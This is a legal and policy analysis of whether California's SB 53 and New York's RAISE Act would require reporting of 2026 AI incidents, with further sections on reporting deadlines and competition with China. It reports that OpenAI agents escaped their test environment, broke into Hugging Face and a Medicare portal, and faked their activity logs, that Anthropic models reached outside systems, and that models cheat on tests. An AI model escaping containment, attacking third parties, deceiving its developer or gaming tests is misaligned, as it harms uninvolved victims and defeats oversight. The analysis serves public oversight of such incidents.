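### Did the companies have to report them?

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident are easy to rule out for the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases. The first is theft of or tampering with a frontier model's weights, but the agents were after other things, and a theft would have counted only if it led to death or injury. The second is a realised catastrophe, and neither case came close to causing the required deaths or damage. The third is a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face fits the description of a loss of control fairly well, since OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and spent days on the internet, but nobody is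 known to have been hurt. The Medicare case would qualify under the third kind only if it led to physical harm, which seems unlikely.

That leaves deception of the developer, which qualifies only if the model does it to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it, and in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

When Arnold and Llerena considered the Hugging Face attack in July, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August the evaluation group METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Faking logs is much closer to deceiving a developer than breaking through a barrier, so the first requirement now looks easier to meet.

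The second condition is probably met too. The law's exclusion for safety evaluations covers only deception that the test was designed to produce. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability, and as Arnold and Llerena point out, it apparently wasn't meant to prompt an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exclusion too broadly when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

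Arnold and Llerena consider the third requirement the hardest to meet, because an attack that caused little financial loss and no injuries falls far short of a disaster that kills 50 people. But it is also reasonable to argue that the requirement was met. The statute lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight as one route to catastrophe, and Snow told legislators that the summer's incidents were the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models autonomously breaking into the live systems of uninvolved parties. Confirmation that a listed danger can occur arguably shows that the risk is higher than people thought. A court could rule either way, and a cautious developer would have filed a report.

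Cal OES took the narrower view. Snow said OpenAI's case "did not meet the threshold", but that was about two weeks before METR published its finding about the logs. In September a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't explain why faked logs wouldn't count.

Some of the public discussion has overlooked deception. The Assembly's background paper says that developers must report incidents resulting in death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, but doesn't mention deception. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, didn't mention it either when she went through the law's thresholds with Snow.

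The case for Anthropic to report was weaker. Guru said Anthropic's models used an internet connection that somebody had left open, and she described no attempt to deceive the company. She also said one of the models wasn't a frontier model. SB 53 encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents involving non-frontier models, according to the statutory text reproduced by Counsel Stack. In the Medicare incident, the case for reporting would depend mostly on whether the agent hid its actions from OpenAI.

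It isn't publicly known whether either company filed a report anyway. Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether the state's portal had received any, and he didn't answer yes or no. He said Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about Hugging Face. Incident reports are confidential, so the public record wouldn't show whether OpenAI had filed one about the Medicare portal either.

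### Deadlines that start at discovery

The dates show how much difference a reporting deadline would have made.

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three cases | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 9–13 July | From April | 18 June |
| Developer found out | 20 July | Between 21 and 30 July | August |
| Disclosure | 21 July, to the public | 30 July, to the public | 10 September, to Australia |
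| Due in California, if reportable | 4 August | 14 August at the latest | Between 16 August and 15 September |
| Due under New York's 72-hour rule, if it had applied | 23 July | 2 August at the latest | Between 4 August and 3 September |

The time before a government can respond has three parts:

delay = time until the developer discovers the event + time until it reports + time until officials act

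The state laws limit only the time between discovering an incident and reporting it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took 11 days from the start of the activity to discover its agents' role and one more day to announce it. Even New York's rule would have allowed two more days. In the Medicare case, between 44 and 74 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew. A shorter deadline could have cut some of the remaining 10 to 40 days, but only if someone had then told Australia.

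Neither law requires anyone to tell a foreign victim. Developers report to a state office. California's office may share the report only with state and federal bodies, so a warning from it would have to reach the victim through the federal government. New York's broader sharing clause might include foreign governments, though this isn't explicit in the law.

A deadline that starts at discovery also doesn't require a company to look for problems. A developer with poor monitoring can discover an incident late and still report it on time. Anthropic found its three cases only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search. If OpenAI had only reported confidentially to Cal OES, Anthropic might not have searched its logs, because the state has no duty to alert other developers. Bauer-Kahan told Snow that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything the state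 would get under SB 53.

When a reporting deadline starts to run may matter more than how many days it allows. California counts from "discovering the critical safety incident", and New York counts from when a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred. Lindsay told the August hearing that he couldn't yet say how the law would classify the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was still investigating. California's deadline, if it applied, had passed six days earlier. Under California's wording, OpenAI could argue that it hadn't discovered a critical safety incident until it knew that the attack was one. New York's wording gives a company less room to delay a report while its lawyers decide whether an incident qualifies.

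A wider definition might have produced a warning before the harm. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, and Snow said that the company saw similar misbehaviour in the weeks before the attack. If the law had required a report on the May activity and OpenAI had discovered it on 31 May, California would have received the report by 15 June, three days before the agent reached the Medicare portal and 24 days before the hacking that led to Hugging Face began. New York's rule would have required the report by 3 June. But the May activity may have looked too minor to report. The outside investigators can't determine whether it did, because OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

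California's fifteen-day deadline is also long for cybersecurity. Guru cited figures from the security company Mandiant showing that attackers took about two months on average to start exploiting a newly discovered software flaw in 2018, but only about five days by 2023. If a model found such a flaw and used it in an incident the law covered, a report filed on the last day could reach officials well after criminals had started using the same flaw.

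### What California can do with a warning

Reports go to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the part of Cal OES that shares information about cyber threats and coordinates the state's response. Snow said that the centre works directly with the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. If a report described a new way to attack water systems, the centre could warn some of the state's 1,300-plus water districts. A cybersecurity unit is a less obvious place to send a report that a model had helped someone design a pathogen, and Cal OES would need to bring in other experts quickly.

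Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. But the section of SB 53 on incident reports doesn't let the office demand more detail, inspect a company or order it to stop a test. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but doesn't have to. The required description can be so brief that officials learn little from it. A complete report could leave out everything Arnold and Llerena list as things they would want to know, including how long the company took to detect the breach, whether it had seen similar behaviour before, and when it planned to restart testing.

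The attorney general can demand answers, as he did when he subpoenaed OpenAI. That power helps the state find out what happened and who is to blame, but it is less useful during an incident, when officials need an answer within hours.

Cal OES can pass incident reports to the federal government, which has the intelligence agencies and most of the national security expertise, but SB 53 doesn't require it to do so or set a deadline. The clause that allows this sharing also omits internal-use summaries, which Arnold and Llerena consider one of the most likely sources of information relevant to national security. If a summary revealed that an unreleased model could help make a biological weapon, Cal OES would at least need legal advice before sending it to Washington, which would delay a document meant to give early warning.

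The office was still preparing for serious reports seven months after the law took effect. Snow told the August hearing that his staff were writing standard operating procedures for them. The office briefed frontier developers on their reporting obligations only after the summer's incidents. Doing both in January would have been better, though a new office can hardly be expected to have practised for an event nobody had seen.

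California also gets help from the companies it monitors. Anthropic has given the state credits for its models and training in how to use them, and Guru said that the state's security operations centre had used the models to find 40 vulnerabilities in a short time. OpenAI has offered several states, including California, free use of its models for authorised security testing. This help strengthens the state's defences, but officials who rely on a company's tools may find it harder to press that company for answers.

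From January 2027, Cal OES must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, with names removed. If the office still holds that the Hugging Face attack wasn't a critical safety incident, the first summary could omit the best-known AI incident of 2026. An empty summary could mean either that nothing serious happened or that the definition excluded what did. Cal OES could help readers tell which by also publishing how many reports it received and how many it judged to be outside the definition, if it believes the law allows that.

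### What New York adds

New York's first yearly report isn't due until January 2028, but it can cover more. According to IRMI, an insurance education publisher, DIGIT must include any information it considers relevant to frontier model safety and any changes to the law it recommends. DIGIT could therefore discuss an attack that no developer had to report. It must also consider sending reports and internal-use summaries to the state's attorney general.

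DIGIT could also use its rulemaking power to require large developers to say in each summary which unreleased models they had assessed. It probably couldn't change the definition of a critical safety incident, because that definition is in the statute.

New York is also paying for some technical expertise. The Paypers reports that the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at Binghamton University, has $55 million in donations and capital and will independently evaluate the safety and security of advanced AI systems. Its researchers could help DIGIT judge whether a company's risk assessment is credible. But the RAISE Act doesn't require developers to give the centre access to unreleased models, which are the ones the internal-use summaries cover. Unless companies volunteer access, the centre will have to work from documents and publicly available models.

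### Widening the definitions

Arnold and Llerena want developers to report loss of control and theft of model weights even when nobody is hurt. They would extend the duty to events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or reveal security failures. To keep the burden low, a company could send a simple notice while dealing with the problem and a full report later.

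Too wide a definition would overwhelm the offices with reports. METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests, so a duty to report every attempt could produce thousands of trivial reports. A duty to report every time a model enters an outside organisation's systems without permission would produce far fewer. Anthropic found three such cases in 141,000 logs. Even if a developer had ten a year and spent 40 hours reporting each one, the work would take about a fifth of one employee's time. Reporting wouldn't delay a release, so this change would add almost nothing to the China-competition objection.

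OpenAI has proposed a similar definition. It wants developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security "and compromise" its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Because of the "and", the definition might not cover an agent that broke into a hospital and shut down its computers without reading any records. It might also exclude another OpenAI model that escaped its test environment in July and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The Legislature could cover the hospital case by replacing "and" with "or", but it would still need a separate rule for a model that escapes without attacking anyone.

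Guru raised another possible gap by asking whether the threshold of 10^26 training operations is still right, since less capable models are now doing dangerous things too. Lowering the threshold would extend the reporting duty to more models, including some from smaller developers, which would be a much bigger change than redefining an incident.

Defenders of SB 53 can answer that legislators can add new kinds of incident without starting again, because California already has a portal, an office that receives the reports and regular contact with the companies. Ziosi and her co-authors take roughly this view in their Carnegie Endowment report. They call the law a critical first step and say that California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to strengthen its evaluation of models and prepare for AI systems that automate AI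 research. They treat how to sort incident information as one of the main choices California has to make early. That seems right, because a wider definition of an incident will send the office more reports of events that turn out to be harmless.

The reply depends on legislators widening the reporting channel. Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, reports that Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills in the next session at another hearing on SB 53 in late October. Leathley also reports that Anthropic had told Governor Newsom in a letter that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks. That would let the state act on a warning, which a wider definition alone wouldn't do.

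Even the legislators who wrote the three state laws doubt that legislation can keep up. In September, Daniel Didech, who wrote the Illinois law, joined Scott Wiener and Alex Bores in asking the leading laboratories to negotiate a safety pact among themselves and have third parties verify it. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that they said AI was likely to advance faster than governments were acting. A bill passed in 2027 might not take effect until 2028. Cal OES could act sooner, without a new law, by finishing its procedures, publishing examples of what it considers deception, and saying whether an agent that fakes its own logs would qualify.

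## How does the value of the laws change with what China does?

The estimates of lost lead so far assume that Chinese developers keep the same pace whatever happens. The Chinese government's choices could change both that pace and how dangerous Chinese models are. The government might restrain developers by making them assess and limit catastrophic risk. It might be indifferent and leave that risk to the companies. Or it might race, pushing developers to overtake American laboratories and accepting more danger as a result.

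The table compares each possibility with a world in which American developers had no serious foreign rival.

| Effect of the laws | China restrains its developers | China is indifferent | China races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public accountability (a benefit) | Worth more: both countries can compare published safety practices | Worth less against misuse, because criminals can switch to Chinese models; unchanged for accidents | Worth more: haste tempts American companies to weaken safeguards, and outsiders can notice |
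| Early warning (a benefit) | Worth more: the two governments can pass warnings on | Worth more: reports on American models suggest what Chinese ones may soon do | Worth more: hurried developers have more accidents, and spies have more reason to steal weights |
| Delay (a cost) | Costs little: Chinese developers spend time on safety too, and a careful rival is less dangerous | Costs something: Chinese developers catch up at their usual pace | Costs most: each lost month brings a careless rival closer |
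| Leakage (a cost) | Costs least: copied safety methods make Chinese models safer | Costs little: companies may use hints about performance and ignore the safety methods | Costs most: spies could use stolen confidential reports to choose targets |

China is probably closest to indifference now, since it leaves catastrophic risk mostly to guidance. President Trump told CBS in November 2026 that "China has no guardrails, by the way", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. That is wrong about public chatbots but closer to the truth about weapons and loss of control. In *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026), from the state-run newspaper 环球时报 (Global Times), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University says China already has a fairly complete system of AI regulation. Her examples are rules for AI agents and for human-like services. The rules for human-like services deal with harms such as emotional dependence,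 so they don't settle whether China has guardrails against catastrophic risk.

### Accidents at home

If an American company's agent shuts down a hospital network in Ohio, the patients suffer whether or not Beijing makes Alibaba report such events. A warning that prevents the next shutdown is worth just as much to patients even if China has no similar requirement.

Transparency laws differ from arms control. When two countries limit their missiles, each gives up something the other fears, so it makes sense to hold out for a matching promise. China gains little from incident reports filed in California, so repealing the reporting requirement until China adopts one would give American negotiators almost nothing to bargain with. California would also lose the reports in the meantime.

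Misuse complicates this argument. If a criminal can download an equally capable Chinese model, safeguards on the American one protect people only until the Chinese model appears, or for about six months if the American lead is six months. But the prospect of such a model also makes early warning more valuable. If an American developer told the state that its unreleased model could help design a pathogen, officials would learn what downloadable models might do later and could prepare before they appeared.

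### Should American rules wait?

Several senior US officials prioritize keeping America's AI lead over China. Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President JD Vance's worry that if America paused AI development to work on safety, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." They also quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who argued in an order on military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Trump has softened a little. He told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", but said he didn't want rules that would leave America in "a deep second position" (bdnews24, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026).

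Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, wants guardrails and thinks America can stay competitive with them. But according to CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"*, he said the outcome would be "obvious" if American companies had guardrails and Chinese ones didn't. He compared AI to the climate: "You can't just address it in one country or one region." The comparison fits limits on AI development better than it fits disclosure. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone else, whereas a state that receives an early warning from disclosure keeps much of the benefit.

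Others don't want to wait. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, argued in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety without losing race* (2026) that America can have both safety and the lead. *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the Colorado senator wants to race China while regulating frontier models the way nuclear weapons and airplanes are regulated. Even Ted Cruz, who attacked "European style regulations" in 2025, now hopes the parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. The podcaster Rob Wiblin says in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.

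Most of these remarks concern pauses or guardrails in general. Someone could share Vance's fear of a pause and still want companies to publish a framework and report incidents. David Sacks, who opposes an "FDA for AI", told Fox Business that there was "very little evidence" of imminent catastrophe but that "we're open to evidence". Incident reports are one way for the government to get such evidence.

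### Stolen weights

In a race, a month of delay matters more, but so does a theft. Suppose spies copied the weights of a model six months ahead of China's best. China would still need chips to run it and would lack some of its developers' knowledge, but it would have a model it could otherwise have built only six months later. The earlier estimate put the delay from the duties' paperwork at three days at most. On average, that loses about as much of the lead as a 1.6% chance of losing six months. A duty that lowered the chance of such a theft by more than 1.6 percentage points would therefore save more of the lead than the delay loses. Reporting can't undo the first theft, but a prompt warning could help other laboratories prevent the next one.

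The laws mostly miss this opportunity, because theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The California Legislature added that condition in late amendments, according to the explainer *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. If nobody is hurt, a theft might still become reportable in only a few ways.

One is the definition of catastrophic risk, which includes the loss of more than $1 billion in property. The statutory text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts intangible property, and a leading model's weights could easily be worth that much. But a frontier model has to cause the loss, for example by carrying out a theft with no meaningful human oversight, so a theft by human spies who broke in and copied the files wouldn't meet the definition. Even if a model did steal the weights, a court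 would have to decide whether copying them amounts to a "loss" when the owner still has the original.

The clause on deception has a similarly odd result. A developer would probably have to report a model that copied out its own weights and hid this from the developer's monitoring, but it would not have to tell the state if a foreign agent did the same thing.

A company could bind itself by promising in its framework to tell the federal government about any theft of weights, but a company that wants to keep thefts secret can leave the promise out. The ban on false statements might apply to a company that kept assuring the public its weights were safe after discovering a theft, but not to one that stayed silent.

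New York could do more without a new statute. DIGIT has the power to add reporting requirements, and it could try to use that power to cover weight theft even when nobody is hurt. Companies might challenge such a rule by arguing that the legislature deliberately limited theft reports to cases with injuries.

Wiblin thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing American weights, but he offers no evidence. A reporting duty without the injury condition would help officials find out whether it is. That duty would also be the easiest safety duty to defend to someone whose main concern is staying ahead of China.

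### What a cooperating China could use

In September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

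Nine days later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, Bessent told CNBC (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi urged the countries to work together so that AI "remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The same day, Trump told other leaders "We oppose any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). The reported agreement falls far short of the formal one on guardrails and testing standards that 17 senators had requested in September (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*).

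Washington can use the incident channel to warn Beijing only about incidents it knows of, and Congress hasn't passed a law requiring frontier developers to report them. California may forward the reports it receives to the federal government, but Cal OES decided that the Hugging Face attack didn't qualify. Chinese companies must report serious network incidents within hours, so Beijing may hear about some domestic attacks sooner than Washington does, though it's unclear whether Beijing would share what it learns.

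Published frameworks and system cards could provide much of the material for the exchange on testing. Officials from both countries could compare the thresholds at which Anthropic and Shanghai AI Laboratory consider a model dangerous, or find risks that only one side tests for. Since the documents are already public, nobody has to negotiate their release.

The companies' disclosures are harder to check. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". A Chinese official has even less reason than a Californian to take an American company at its word. The threat of penalties for false statements makes the documents more credible than a voluntary pledge, but the official would also have to trust California's attorney general to enforce the law.

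American researchers can download and test many leading Chinese models. Chinese researchers can't download the closed American models, so they depend more on what the developers publish. But neither side can test models that the other side's companies keep for internal use.

Self-descriptions are therefore good enough for comparing methods and might help each side write better tests, but they aren't enough for an agreement in which each country slows its developers only if the other does too. The California report borrowed the phrase "trust but verify", which Ronald Reagan used when he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a missile treaty in 1987. That treaty let each side inspect the other's sites, but SB 53 doesn't provide for inspectors. Illinois's audits would help from 2028, though Beijing might not trust an auditor the developer had hired.

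### When a careless rival takes the lead

The strongest argument that the laws' value depends on China accepts that they prevent some accidents at home. If they also let a less careful rival take the lead, the added danger from abroad could be greater than the danger they remove. The laws are worth keeping if:

benefit of domestic warning > increase in the chance of losing the lead × harm of losing it

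The middle term counts only the increase in China's chance of taking the lead that these duties cause. If that chance were 30% without the laws and 30.3% with them, the increase would be 0.3 percentage points. Multiplying the harm by the whole 30.3% would wrongly attribute to the laws the risk that comes from other factors, such as China's engineers and power stations.

The following example covers two years. Apart from the three-day delay, its numbers are invented to show how the arithmetic works:

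- An AI catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. American developers have a 5% chance of causing one, and the duties cut that chance by a fiftieth, to 4.9%. The benefit is 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion.
- The duties cost three days of lead, and each lost month raises China's chance of taking the lead by 3 percentage points. The increase is 0.3 points.
- A less careful leader would raise the chance of a catastrophe by 10 points, so losing the lead would do $100 billion of expected harm. The cost of the duties is 0.3% of that, or $0.3 billion.

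| Change to the example | Benefit | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | $0.3 billion | Keep |
| China restrains its developers, so its lead adds only 1 point of risk | $1 billion | $0.03 billion | Keep |
| China races: a lost month adds 5 points, and its lead adds 30 points of risk | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | Repeal |
| The duties cost two weeks | $1 billion | $1.4 billion | Repeal |
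| The duties cut American risk by 0.5%, not 2% | $0.25 billion | $0.3 billion | Repeal |
| Losing the lead does $1 trillion of harm | $1 billion | $3 billion | Repeal |

China's behaviour can therefore change whether the laws are worth keeping, but racing affects more than one number. If it also made American developers hurry, raising their own chance of causing a catastrophe from 5% to 8%, the benefit would rise to $1.6 billion, just enough to make the laws worth keeping.

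If losing the lead is harmful only because it makes a catastrophe more likely, the cost of a catastrophe doesn't affect whether the laws are worthwhile, since making it ten times as costly multiplies both their benefit and their cost by ten. Vance, however, worries about Chinese power even if Chinese AI works perfectly. That harm adds only to the laws' cost. Its size decides the result, and people disagree about it far more than they disagree about a few days of paperwork. If the harm is $1 trillion, one day of delay cancels the whole benefit in the example, and a three-day delay would be worthwhile only if the duties cut American risk by more than 6%.

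Someone who believes that number can consistently oppose even light disclosure duties, but the same number makes the theft of model weights look much worse. If each lost month still adds 3 points, a 1% chance of a theft that wipes out six months of lead costs an expected $1.8 billion. A critic who shares Vance's fear therefore has a strong reason to want the injury condition removed, whatever happens to the rest of the law.
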